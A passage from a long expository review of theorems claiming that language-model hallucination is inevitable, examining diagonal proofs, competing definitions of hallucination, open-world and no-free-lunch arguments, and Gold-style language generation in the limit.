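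Their second reason is better. The budget for reasoning tokens is finite, and some tasks can grow to exceed any budget. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, while 30 need more than a billion. Longer reasoning therefore raises the size at which a model runs out of tokens, sometimes by a lot, but does not remove the limit.

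Reasoning can also lead to a faster method. Xu and colleagues use the example of the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The obvious recursive program recomputes the same numbers and takes exponential time, but a program that stores its earlier results needs only about n additions to reach the nth number. Xu and colleagues think prompting works partly by steering models towards such methods. No method can avoid exponential time when the answer itself has 2ⁿ lines, and adding layers to a model won't change that.

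A model with external tools is not restricted to the computation the transformer can do itself. It can write a ten-line program for the Tower of Hanoi and have an ordinary computer print the moves. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than one model alone, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theorem covers agents. The computer has limits too. At a billion strings per second, it would take about 40 trillion years to list every string of length 100 over a two-letter alphabet.

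### Limited memory and the "oracle escape"

Shi and colleagues arrange the limits in a hierarchy. Diagonalization and uncomputability come first, followed by limited capacity, which they suspect is the most common cause of trouble in practice. They measure capacity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about as long as the record.

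The proof supposes that the correct answer to one question is a random string too long for the model to store. Nothing else the model has learned helps it work out the string, so it gives the string almost no probability. Shi and colleagues' everyday example is a request to recite the third paragraph on page 78 of *1984*. The premise is sound, since a one-gigabyte model can't store two gigabytes of coin tosses. They write that the model is forced to compress, which can lead to paraphrase or fabrication, but it could also reply that it doesn't have the text.

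They propose an oracle as a solution, meaning an idealised device that holds every correct answer. They treat retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, as a model with an oracle. To show that models without one must fail, they take a model, ask it about its own output, and define the oracle's answer to contradict the model's. This produces a different oracle for each model, but the theorem requires a single oracle for all of them. An oracle for the halting problem, which they use earlier in the hierarchy, would meet that requirement.

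The comparison with retrieval is harder to defend. A model with a stored database is still a program, so the halting theorem applies to it too. Retrieval can fix the capacity problem, because a system with the novel in its database can copy out the paragraph. But the database won't contain the answer to an arbitrary halting question unless someone has already worked it out.

Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, claim that their limits extend to machines with oracles. The two claims are compatible at least for halting. A halting oracle for ordinary programs can determine whether each of them halts, but no program that uses this oracle can determine this for every program that also uses it.

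Shi and colleagues propose continual learning as a second way to avoid hallucination, in which the model learns new information instead of looking it up each time. Their theorem about it compares the resources used by updates and lookups. If one update uses as much as 500 lookups, it saves resources once users have asked for the fact more than 500 times. They also suggest that each update raises the model's capacity, but a network of fixed size can't keep gaining capacity forever. Every updated model is also still computable, and Xu and colleagues' theorems already cover models that never stop training.

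### Inference as an auction of ideas

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Michal Karpowicz of Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw argues that a good answer has to meet four requirements and that no model can meet them all. The argument uses no undecidable or hard problems.

Karpowicz opens with a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has learned that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. An answer that invents an agreement is false. If the answer is only that the model has no information, it leaves out what the model has learned. A third possible answer is that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but the model has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz grants that this answer is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it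 may seem less satisfying than the invented one. The example therefore doesn't establish a conflict, so the proof has to.

The proof treats a model's components, such as the attention heads that pick out relevant earlier words, as bidders in an auction. Each has private knowledge and submits a bid, and a rule turns the bids into a reply. A component's utility is the value it places on the reply minus a payment, which stands for things like training penalties. The requirements then become conditions on the auction:

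| Requirement | Intended meaning | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Components represent their knowledge accurately | No component gains by misreporting, whatever the others do |
| Semantic information conservation | The reply adds nothing beyond the question and accessible knowledge | All payments add up to zero |
| Relevant knowledge revelation | Components contribute what they know | Honest reporting never gives a component negative utility |
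| Knowledge-constrained optimality | The reply is the best that accessible knowledge allows | The reply is as close to the ground truth as that knowledge permits |

The key step is a theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. It fixes the form of the payments in any auction that is both truthful and optimal, so that what a bidder pays must depend on the others' valuations. Such payments needn't add up to zero. Suppose Ann values a painting at £10 and Bob values it at £7. If the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, both do best by bidding honestly, and Ann pays £7. The seller could bring the total to zero by giving the £7 to Bob, but then Bob would gain by bidding £9.99. In Karpowicz's proof, the payments sum to less than zero, which violates conservation.

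The conservation requirement is the weakest part of the proof. Karpowicz proves a lemma connecting zero-sum payments to replies that add no new information. In the lemma, the payments measure how much each component adds to the reply. None of these amounts can be negative, so if they add up to zero, each of them is zero, and the reply carries exactly as much information as the question. Under this reading, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France violates conservation, even though the answer is true and part of the model's knowledge. Conservation in this sense unsurprisingly conflicts with a requirement to use relevant knowledge.

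Breaking the requirement does not produce falsehoods either. A model could violate the condition of zero-sum payments, meet the other three conditions and give the best reply its knowledge allows. This would be consistent with the theorem, and every statement in the reply could be true.

The paper's description of truthfulness changed between versions. The first version, from 2025, calls the requirement "truthful (non-hallucinatory) response generation", which sounds like a property of the reply. A later version, which cites work from 2026, says that components must not misrepresent their knowledge, and uses the economics term for this, incentive compatibility. Both versions define the requirement with the same inequality, and the later description fits it better. A component that has learned a wrong birthday and passes it on faithfully is truthful in this sense, even though the reply is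 false.

The later version also narrows the theorem. The first version covers any question that requires combining knowledge from several components. It assumes that the components' knowledge is statistically independent, which Karpowicz calls controversial because attention heads share signals. In the later version, combining several facts is not enough, and the impossibility depends on a condition called contestation, roughly that the components have a relevant fact in common, so that their contributions overlap in a way the payments cannot balance. The impossibility does not apply to components whose contributions to the reply are fully separate. Karpowicz leaves open whether real transformers behave like the model in which the overlap causes the impossibility, and calls this an architectural hypothesis.

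## Treating hallucination as disagreement with a ground-truth function

In most of the proofs so far, a model hallucinates when its output differs from the ground-truth function's. People usually mean something narrower. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), quote Merriam-Webster, which defines a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. Researchers haven't settled on one meaning either. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of literature from 2013 to 2023, found 333 records that define the term. Xu and colleagues use a ground-truth function because defining factual error in the real world would require a formal theory of meaning, which is still an open problem. Their choice makes the theorems provable, but it introduces five assumptions that may not hold for ordinary questions.

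### Five assumptions

In the formal world, the question "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?" has exactly one correct output, the string "Fish". "A fish" and "Sharks are fish" are different strings, so both count as errors, and a model could hallucinate in this sense without stating a falsehood. Suzuki and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a set of acceptable answers, which can contain all three strings as well as replies that reject the terms of the question. For example, they consider whether the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is true. It can be neither proved nor disproved under ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and they accept that as an answer.

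With replies like this available, they assume that every question has at least one acceptable answer. The impossibility result still holds, because a set of acceptable answers can have just one member, as each set does in their proof. Even if every question has an acceptable answer, there may be no program that can find one for every question. For example, if ZFC is consistent, no program can correctly sort all mathematical statements into those that are provable in ZFC, those that are refutable in ZFC and those that are neither.

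A second assumption is that the truth stays fixed. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, and Suzuki and colleagues say they ignore such changes between eras. Putting the date and the country into the question mostly solves this. "Is the shop on the corner open?" is harder, because the right answer depends on who is asking and where, and a function of the words alone doesn't have those as inputs.

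The definition also counts all errors alike. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, points out that in a consultation summary for a doctor, wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't. A system that makes more errors can therefore be better if fewer of them are harmful.

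Reiter would also count some literally true statements as hallucinations. In one example, a basketball report says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. This would also be an error under the ground-truth definition, but only because that definition includes every departure from the correct output.

The fourth assumption is that the model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it sometimes answered 2 and sometimes 3, so there was no single output to compare with the correct answer, 1. If a model answered 1 nine times out of ten, the definition wouldn't determine whether it hallucinates on this question.

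Suzuki and colleagues can leave out randomness because they want to show that a good model exists, and one deterministic example is enough. An impossibility proof has to cover every model, including those that use randomness. The proof by Xu and colleagues is easy to extend to such models on ordinary computers, which calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. With a given seed the model is deterministic, and a program can list all the seeds. Their first theorem then gives one ground-truth function on which the model errs with every seed, though possibly on different questions for different seeds.

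Finally, the model learns about the truth only from pairs of questions and correct answers. No collection of past pairs contains the answer to "Is my train late?", but a chatbot that can check the live departures board may answer correctly.

### Rival definitions

On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible but false statements, and in their 2026 *Nature* article they add that these statements are confident. Their proofs start from a broader division of plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, which can include a misspelled greeting such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?". To apply the results to hallucination, they count as errors only the plausible outputs that contain at least one plausible falsehood. This excludes gibberish and harmless rewording, but someone still has to judge what is plausible.

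*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses an older definition, in which generated content is a hallucination if it is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. It doesn't mention truth, so if a newspaper article gives the wrong date for a battle and a model's summary corrects it, the corrected date is a hallucination by this definition but not by OpenAI's.

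Even when there is a source, researchers classify the same sentence differently. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) considers a system that must express three facts: x is a restaurant, it serves Italian food, and it is cheap. One output is "x is a veggie restaurant", which the facts neither support nor rule out. Another is "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts them. One published scheme labels both as hallucination plus omission, so it can't distinguish an unsupported claim from a contradiction. The scheme in Ji and colleagues' survey does distinguish them, but has no category for an output that only leaves out the price.

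Van Deemter proposes asking whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. An output can then be too weak, too strong, unrelated to the input or contradict it. This works well when the output should express everything in the input. A summary is meant to leave things out, so only part of the test applies. An open-ended question has no input that the answer should restate, so the test has to become whether the answer is objectively true. Van Deemter doubts that anyone can always settle this, for instance for a political essay. The impossibility theorems are about models that answer arbitrary questions, where the definition of hallucination is least reliable.

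Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to reconcile these approaches. They imagine a model that has read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summaries might call this a hallucination, while one working on general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the word to specify three things:

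- the reference world, which determines what is true
- which part of that world the model can see
- which source wins when sources conflict

An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. Using a fixed answer key, as Xu and colleagues do, is a special case of this definition.

This definition is clearer than the others but doesn't quite unify them. A claim whose truth is unknown doesn't count, so a detail that the source neither supports nor contradicts is no longer a hallucination unless the test's designer treats anything missing from the source as false. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude answers that a model gives confidently despite being uncertain, which they attribute to incentives rather than a wrong picture of the world. But their formal definition depends only on whether the claims are false, so a wrong guess at someone's birthday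 still counts as a hallucination.

The definitions treat four sample outputs as follows:

| Definition | "A fish" where the key has "Fish" | Made-up birthday | True detail missing from the source | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, unless the key has it | Hallucination |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Not if the set includes it | Hallucination | Depends on the set | Hallucination |
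| Kalai and colleagues | No | Hallucination | No | No |
| Ji and colleagues | No | Only if "source" includes general knowledge | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Hallucination | Usually not | No |

### Bowen Xu's objections and the open world

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu accepts that hallucination is inevitable but gives three reasons for rejecting the justification offered by Xu and colleagues (a different Xu).

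One objection is that not every error is a hallucination. People also make mistakes because they lack information or because the standard of correctness has changed. Bowen Xu imagines a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. When the model answers 2, the tester says the answer is 3. Once the model learns to answer 3, the tester says it is 4. No learner could satisfy this tester, and it would be odd to call the failures hallucinations.

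The example is a little unfair, because the ground-truth function of Xu and colleagues always gives the same answer to a question. If it gives 3 for 1 + 1, a model can learn that. The guaranteed errors occur on other questions. But the proof defines the answers to those questions so that they contradict the model, so the objection to calling the result hallucination still applies.

Bowen Xu also objects that the proofs need infinitely many questions, while real inputs and outputs have limited length. A model could therefore, in theory, memorize the answer to every possible question. The objection is correct, as it was for halting questions of limited length, but it only shows that such memorization is logically possible, not that it is practical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

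The remaining objection is to the assumption that each question has a single correct answer. Many sentences can express the same meaning, and "I don't know" differs from the correct answer without simply being wrong. Suzuki and colleagues address the first problem by defining a set of acceptable answers, but their theorem shows that this change alone doesn't let models avoid hallucination. How to count "I don't know" is a separate question.

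Bowen Xu's replacement argument is about generalization, which means applying what one has learned to new cases. It starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learner is better than any other without some assumption about the new cases. For example, two unseen yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of correct answers. Whatever a learner guesses, it gets both right under one pair, one right under two pairs, and neither right under the last. It averages one right answer out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

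In what Bowen Xu calls a closed world, the patterns in the training data continue to hold, and more data can make errors rare. An open world has no bounds on space, time or the range of tasks, so past data may not be enough to predict new cases. For example, Bertrand Russell's turkey is fed at the same time every day, so it expects to be fed as usual on the day it is slaughtered.

This leads to a classification of errors:

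- **False memorization** contradicts something in the training data. More training can correct it.
- **False generalization** goes wrong on something new. Bowen Xu considers this inevitable in an open world.
- **Outdated knowledge**, such as naming Chang'an as the capital of China, is an error but not a hallucination.

A model could avoid false generalization by answering "I don't know" to everything it hasn't memorized. Bowen Xu rejects this approach because a machine that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

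The argument is closer to ordinary use than diagonalization is, because people do ask about things that the training data don't settle. But it doesn't prove its conclusion. If past data leave a new case open, a learner may get it wrong, but it may also get it right, as the turkey did every day but one. To show that a learner will make errors, the argument needs an assumption about how many open cases there are and how likely an error is on each. If there are 1,000 and the model has an independent 1% chance of error on each, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no errors. That is a good reason to expect errors, but it relies on a stable error rate, which isn't guaranteed in an open world.

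The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it gives equal weight to all possible truths, including ones where the sun rises at random. Bowen Xu doesn't think the real world is like that, and notes that no agent could adapt to a wholly unstable environment.

The classification also fits the argument badly. The turkey seems to have relied on a past regularity that stopped holding, which Bowen Xu would class as outdated knowledge. Xu describes false generalization as missing an answer that isn't in the training data but that a person could infer. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday, so on a literal reading, a made-up birthday that contradicts nothing in the training data fits neither type, although it is a standard example of hallucination.

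### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues extend their theorems to actual chatbots by arguing that the formal world is part of the real world and that real models are computable, so nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. This conclusion follows only under reading (b), that every model errs on the actual ground-truth function.

Each ground-truth function has its own formal world. The one in which a shark is a fish may well be part of the real world, but the one in which the capital of France is "Fish" isn't, and the proof produces worlds of the second kind. A model that can't match every possible ground-truth function may still match the one that describes the real world.

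Mohsin and colleagues make the same leap when they conclude that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible", though they add that their argument assumes a ground-truth function that can be defined outside the list of models. Diagonalization constructs such a function, but that function need not have anything to do with the questions people ask.

For the inference to go through, the following would have to be true of real questions:

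- Each question has a definite answer, or a definite set of acceptable answers.
- There are infinitely many questions, and the model must answer them all.
- The model learns about the answers only from its training pairs.
- No program answers all the questions acceptably.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. The birthdays of everyone alive make up a finite list, so a program can give them all correctly by looking them up in a table. A particular model may lack the table, but that is a problem of missing data, which the theorems don't address. Suzuki and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that the truth is computable, which is a fair reply to anyone who promises perfect learning. But proving that every model errs requires a guarantee that the truth is *not* computable.

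Halting questions do meet the last condition. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users naturally ask them, for example "Will this loop terminate?", although for many such loops the answer is easy to determine. Another of their examples, a request for a sentence that the model cannot generate, is impossible to satisfy.

The diagonal argument can also produce a question about the real world. For any deterministic model, someone could write a program that gives a copy of the model its own text and the question "What one word will this program print?" The program prints "Mammal" if the copy answers "Fish", and "Fish" if it answers anything else. Any definite answer from the model is then false about an actual program rather than an invented geography. This is a better basis for the inference than the formal world, but it yields only one contrived question per model. The program's text also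 has to include the whole model, and a large model consists of billions of numbers, far too many to fit into its prompt.

Xu and colleagues exempt a large class of systems by calling Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to models that draw on outside knowledge. They also note that ChatGPT had already started to use search engines, code interpreters and calculators. Their claim about practical implications is therefore narrower than the one in their abstract, and covers models that learn only from input-output pairs and that people use as general problem solvers.

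This exemption is too broad in one respect. A model with a stored database is still a program, so if the database is compiled before the ground-truth function is chosen, some choice of that function will make the whole system err. The exemption makes sense only if the outside source's contents depend on the ground truth, as a departures board depends on where the trains are. Even then, the source rules out errors only on the questions it covers.

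Liu and colleagues describe retrieval as changing how much of the reference world a model can access. They accept that retrieval greatly reduces hallucination on factual questions, but a model can still misinterpret the retrieved documents, and documents help less with questions that call for inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. The documents can also be wrong. Karpowicz notes that checking a reply against approved evidence shows only that the reply is faithful to that evidence. For example, a chatbot that accurately repeats the wrong platform number from a departures board will still misdirect the passenger.

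## The objection that the theorems apply to any reasoner

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a rule that turns questions into answers, and their proofs don't depend on what happens inside it. Imamura explicitly allows the system to be "neural, symbolic, statistical, rule-based, or hybrid". Pocket calculators and reference librarians also turn questions into answers, so we may learn nothing about language models in particular from the theorems.

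People who find the theorems trivial have at least three different complaints:

- The proofs work just as well for calculators, encyclopedias and people. Bowen Xu writes of the problems that theorists list as too hard for language models that "humans also cannot solve those problems for the same reasons".
- The theorems restate the known fact that no learner succeeds on every possible truth. Even a sympathetic paper, *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the result down to the fact that language models "cannot know everything".
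- Most mathematical functions are not computable, and computers are useful anyway. Suzuki and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about the practical meaning of diagonal arguments.

### A librarian with a card file

A hypothetical reference librarian takes only questions with numerical answers. If her card file has a card for the question, she reads out the answer on it. Otherwise she looks up the subject in an encyclopedia and reads out the first number in the entry, or "0" if she finds none. After she answers each question, a colleague tells her the correct answer, and she writes it on a new card.

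Now define the correct answers as in the diagonal proofs. The correct answer to each new question is whatever she would answer, plus one.

| Question | Cards in the file | Her answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the town's bridge open? | 0 | 1894 | 1895 |
| How many metres high is the church tower? | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| How many members does the council have? | 2 | 31 | 32 |
| How many dragons live in the river? | 3 | 0 | 1 |

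The librarian never repeats a mistake, but however many cards she has, she gets the next question wrong. This is Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues with a librarian in place of the model, and every step of the proof is the same. A better encyclopedia wouldn't help, because if the new edition gives 1895 for the bridge, the construction makes the correct answer 1896. A committee wouldn't help either, since three librarians who vote by a fixed rule are also a procedure for answering questions. A calculator doesn't learn, so one question is enough to prove the result for it. If it shows 5 for 2 + 3, we can set the correct answer to 6.

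None of this is a reason to distrust the librarian, because the bridge in the actual town may well have opened in 1894. By the same reasoning, the theorem is no reason to distrust a chatbot. Anyone who thinks chatbots are less reliable than librarians needs other evidence.

Xu and colleagues see generality as an advantage of their result over Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate, which covers only calibrated models. But the narrower result can help explain why a base model makes up birthdays and an encyclopedia doesn't, whereas Xu and colleagues' Theorem 3 can't, because it applies to both. The complaint about calculators and librarians is therefore a good objection to the diagonal proofs, but it doesn't apply to the calibration result.

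### Whether people are included

To apply the construction to a person, we have to assume that she gives a definite answer to every question (silence can count as one), that her answer depends only on the question and what she has learned so far, and that the questions never run out. Real people don't fit this description, because someone who answered one question per second for 100 years would answer only about 3 billion, and a finite table could hold all the right answers. But real chatbots also have limits on their prompts, so this doesn't distinguish people from machines.

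The basic result doesn't require human thought to be computable, because we can add one to a person's answer however they arrived at it. Computability matters if a program has to be able to calculate the resulting correct answer, or if the questions have answers that are already fixed, such as whether a given program halts. A computable system that must answer Yes or No to every such question gets some of them wrong. Imamura calls this an "immediate consequence" of classical theorems and labels the formal statement trivial. A person whose thinking no program could reproduce might, in principle, answer every such question correctly.

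Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) discusses the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines. Every machine answers some question about a machine's behavior wrongly or never answers it, and some people took this as a sign of human superiority. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that we "too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to take much pride in a machine's mistake. He added that a person who catches one machine in an error has outdone only that machine, since another may answer the same question correctly.

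In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that the human mind is not a computer. He relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent system of arithmetic whose proofs a program can check leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas argued that a human can see that this statement is true, so the human mind can't be equivalent to any such system. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument.

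The usual reply is that the human knows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To know that the statement is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent. If the system were as complicated as her own mind, she might have no way to tell.

Krajewski (2020) concludes in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that both versions fail and that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is non-mechanical. According to Koellner, Gödel didn't claim that they do. The argument still keeps returning, and Raatikainen attributes this in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* to how natural and attractive the idea seems. The argument's failure doesn't prove that human thought is computable, so that question remains open.

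Whether Lucas was right matters little for hallucination. If he were, people would have an advantage over machines on certain statements of arithmetic, but they would still have no special way of knowing strangers' birthdays.

### No free lunch

The No Free Lunch theorem, which Bowen Xu also relies on, implies that no learner succeeds on every possible truth. All learners do equally well on questions they haven't seen when their results are averaged over all possible answers, so a learner that does better on some truths must do worse on others.

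A learner can therefore beat guessing only if it favours some possible answers in advance and the true answer is one of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls these restrictive assumptions inductive biases and writes that every learning algorithm must have some. For example, a learner that assumes similar questions have similar answers will predict house prices well and telephone numbers badly.

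If the diagonal theorems established only this, they would not be new. Suzuki and colleagues describe their own theorems as "straightforwardly derived" from either computability theory or the no-free-lunch theorem. They claim credit for putting the two theories in one framework, not for new proof techniques.

Xu and colleagues argue that older results of this kind don't answer their question. It was already known that the set of all computable functions is not PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that no learner can be guaranteed to reach a low error rate with high probability in a reasonable time. Their own theorem allows the learner unlimited time and examples. This is a real difference, because with unlimited time a learner that faced only 1,000 questions could become flawless by waiting to see every answer, but the formal world has infinitely many questions.

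Another difference is that the truths in Theorem 3 are all computable, so each has a pattern that some program reproduces. Sterkenburg describes a predictor that eventually picks up every such pattern. It weights hypotheses by their past success, much as Barzdiņš and Freivald's learner does, but it covers every computable hypothesis.

Its mistakes are also limited. Each prediction's error can be measured in bits, with one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of one half, and more if the probability was lower. If the correct hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million and predicts the sequence with certainty, the predictor's total error never exceeds about 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

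But no program can carry out this method. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Putnam's 1963 argument, which shows that no computable predictor could do as well. For any such predictor, there is a sequence in which each outcome is one the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% then gets a dry day, and one who puts it at 20% gets a wet one. The forecaster's loss is at least one bit a day, or at least 1,000 bits after 1,000 days. If the forecaster's method is computable, so is the weather, and a program that calculated the weather would have no loss.

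Theorem 3 goes beyond the no-free-lunch theorems because it shows that a computable learner can fail forever even when the truth is computable and an uncomputable learner would succeed. But Putnam and Gold had already shown this in the 1960s, so the objection that the result was known still holds.

### Useful computers and impossible promises

Almost all functions are uncomputable, because programs can be put in a numbered list and functions can't. This rarely bothers anyone, because the functions people need for payrolls or train timetables are computable. It therefore takes a further argument to get from "some truths are out of reach" to "this tool will fail at its job". Xu and colleagues partly agree. In an appendix, they defend using language models where speed matters more than precision, and suggest that people check the output where precision is critical.

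Still, a limit can be both trivial and useful. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so no program can shrink every file and restore them all perfectly. The proof takes one line and covers every compression program anyone will ever write. Ordinary compression programs still shrink most text documents, but if someone advertises one that shrinks every file without loss, we know the claim is false without testing it.

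Theorem 3 refutes a similar promise, that some training procedure will end in zero errors whatever the truth turns out to be. The theorem also covers librarians, but that doesn't weaken the refutation, because the promise would be false for them too. But few useful products depend on a promise that strong. A company that offers a legal search tool with no invented cases is making a claim about actual case law, and the theorem does not rule that claim out.

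A similar objection applies to the corollary that a model can't cure itself of hallucination by checking its own answers. The corollary correctly rules out self-checking that works for every possible truth. But a writer and an editor who both follow fixed procedures also count as a single reasoner, and there is some possible truth about which the pair will answer wrongly. The corollary therefore gives no reason to prefer an outside checker to self-checking. One would have to measure which catches more errors.

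Defenders of the theorems can also point out that companies sell chatbots, unlike people, as general problem solvers. Patients don't ask their cardiologist about tax, but users ask a chatbot about both. This is a good reason to worry more about a chatbot's errors, but it doesn't make the theorem more relevant, because "general" has two meanings here. A chatbot is general in that it covers many subjects, such as hearts, tax and cookery, but there is only one actual truth about them. Theorem 3 is about succeeding on all possible truths, and it applies even to the librarian, who took only questions about numbers.

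The objection most weakens the claim by Xu and colleagues, presented as a direct corollary of their result, that language models cannot be used automatically for safety-critical decisions without external aids such as human control. The same reasoning would rule out automatic railway signals, whose software is also computable and so wrong under some possible ground truth. If human thought is computable, adding a person only produces a larger computable system, which the theorems also cover. Xu and colleagues suggest that humane judgement may be "very difficult, if not impossible, to compute", but Lucas and Penrose tried to prove that impossibility and failed.

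Their better reason is that outside aids supply information that the training examples lack. A signalman who looks down the track supplies such information, but so does a camera.

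## Whether a learner can come to produce only true statements

The theorems of Xu and colleagues concern a model that has to answer every question. A model that can choose what to say has an easier task. If you know only that 4 and 6 are in the set of multiples of some whole number, you can't tell whether 7 is, but you can safely add 8. Learning theorists took up this task in 2024. Their central result is that a learner that sees only true statements can reach a point after which every new statement it makes is true.

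### The game of Gold and Angluin

The theory builds on a game that Gold introduced in 1967. A "language" in this game is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements.

1. The learner and an adversary both know a collection of candidate languages.
2. The adversary secretly picks one of them, the target language.
3. The adversary reveals members of the target one at a time, in any order. Every member has to appear eventually.
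4. After each example the learner responds. Nobody tells it whether the response was right, and it never sees a statement labelled as false.

In identification, the learner guesses which candidate is the target and wins if its guesses are all correct from some finite moment on. In generation, it responds with a string and wins if, from some finite moment on, every string it produces is a member of the target that the adversary hasn't shown yet. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) interprets the target as the facts of the world and everything outside it as hallucination.

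Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the adversary shows 4 and then 6. Only 1 and 2 divide both numbers, so the target is either all positive integers or the even numbers. Any new even number belongs to both, so a generator can safely output 8 or 100. An identifier should guess the even numbers, because if the target is all positive integers, an odd number will eventually appear and rule out that guess.

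Identification fails on other collections that look just as simple. Let the candidates be the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upwards. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the target. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the target is all integers, but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often. Generation on the same collection is trivial, since a learner that has seen 5 can output 6, 7 and 8.

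Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification in 1980. Every candidate must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess that candidate without the risk that the guess is too large. The multiples of 6 have the tell-tale {6}. "All integers" has none in the collection above, because any finite set of integers has a lowest member, say −40, and is therefore also contained in the smaller candidate "everything from −40 upwards". If the learner has to be a program, a program must also be able to list the tell-tales.

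### Generation without identification

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) proved that generation is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, including those that don't meet Angluin's condition. The learner only has to be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language.

The obvious method, using the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples, can fail when a candidate that contains everything in the target and more comes before it. If the list starts with all positive integers and the target is the even numbers, no example will rule out the first candidate, and the learner may output odd numbers forever.

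Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner looks for critical candidates instead. A candidate is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. For instance, suppose the multiples of 2 come before the multiples of 3 in the list. After the examples 6 and 12, both fit, but the multiples of 3 are not critical because some of them are not multiples of 2. The critical candidates form a chain, each inside the one before. At step t, the learner considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs its smallest member that has not yet appeared as an example or an output.

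Here is how it does when the target is the even numbers:

| Step | Example | Critical candidates among the first t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Multiples of 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 8 | Multiples of 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | Multiples of 1, 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | Multiples of 1, 2, 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | Multiples of 1, 2 | 10 |

At step 4 the learner's choice is too small, but this does no harm, because every multiple of 4 is even.

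For the general proof, suppose the target is number 12 on the list. If any of the 11 earlier candidates lacks a member of the target, the adversary must eventually reveal that member, which rules the candidate out. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the whole target, so the target becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the target. From then on, the learner picks either the target or a subset of it and makes no more errors, although it never finds out that it has reached this point.

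### The cost in breadth

A learner can avoid false statements forever while producing only a small part of what is true. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model that only outputs "I am a language model". Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* that a learner whose target is all positive integers can avoid errors by naming only powers of 10. Researchers call this narrowness mode collapse, and its opposite breadth.

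Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own method can collapse in this way. Suppose the target is the first candidate, all positive integers, and the other candidates are the numbers from 1 to n plus all powers of 10, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary shows every number twice, in increasing order. When 57 appears, the target could still be the numbers up to 57 plus the powers of 10. That candidate is the last critical one, so the learner outputs a power of 10. It does the same after 58, 59 and every later number.

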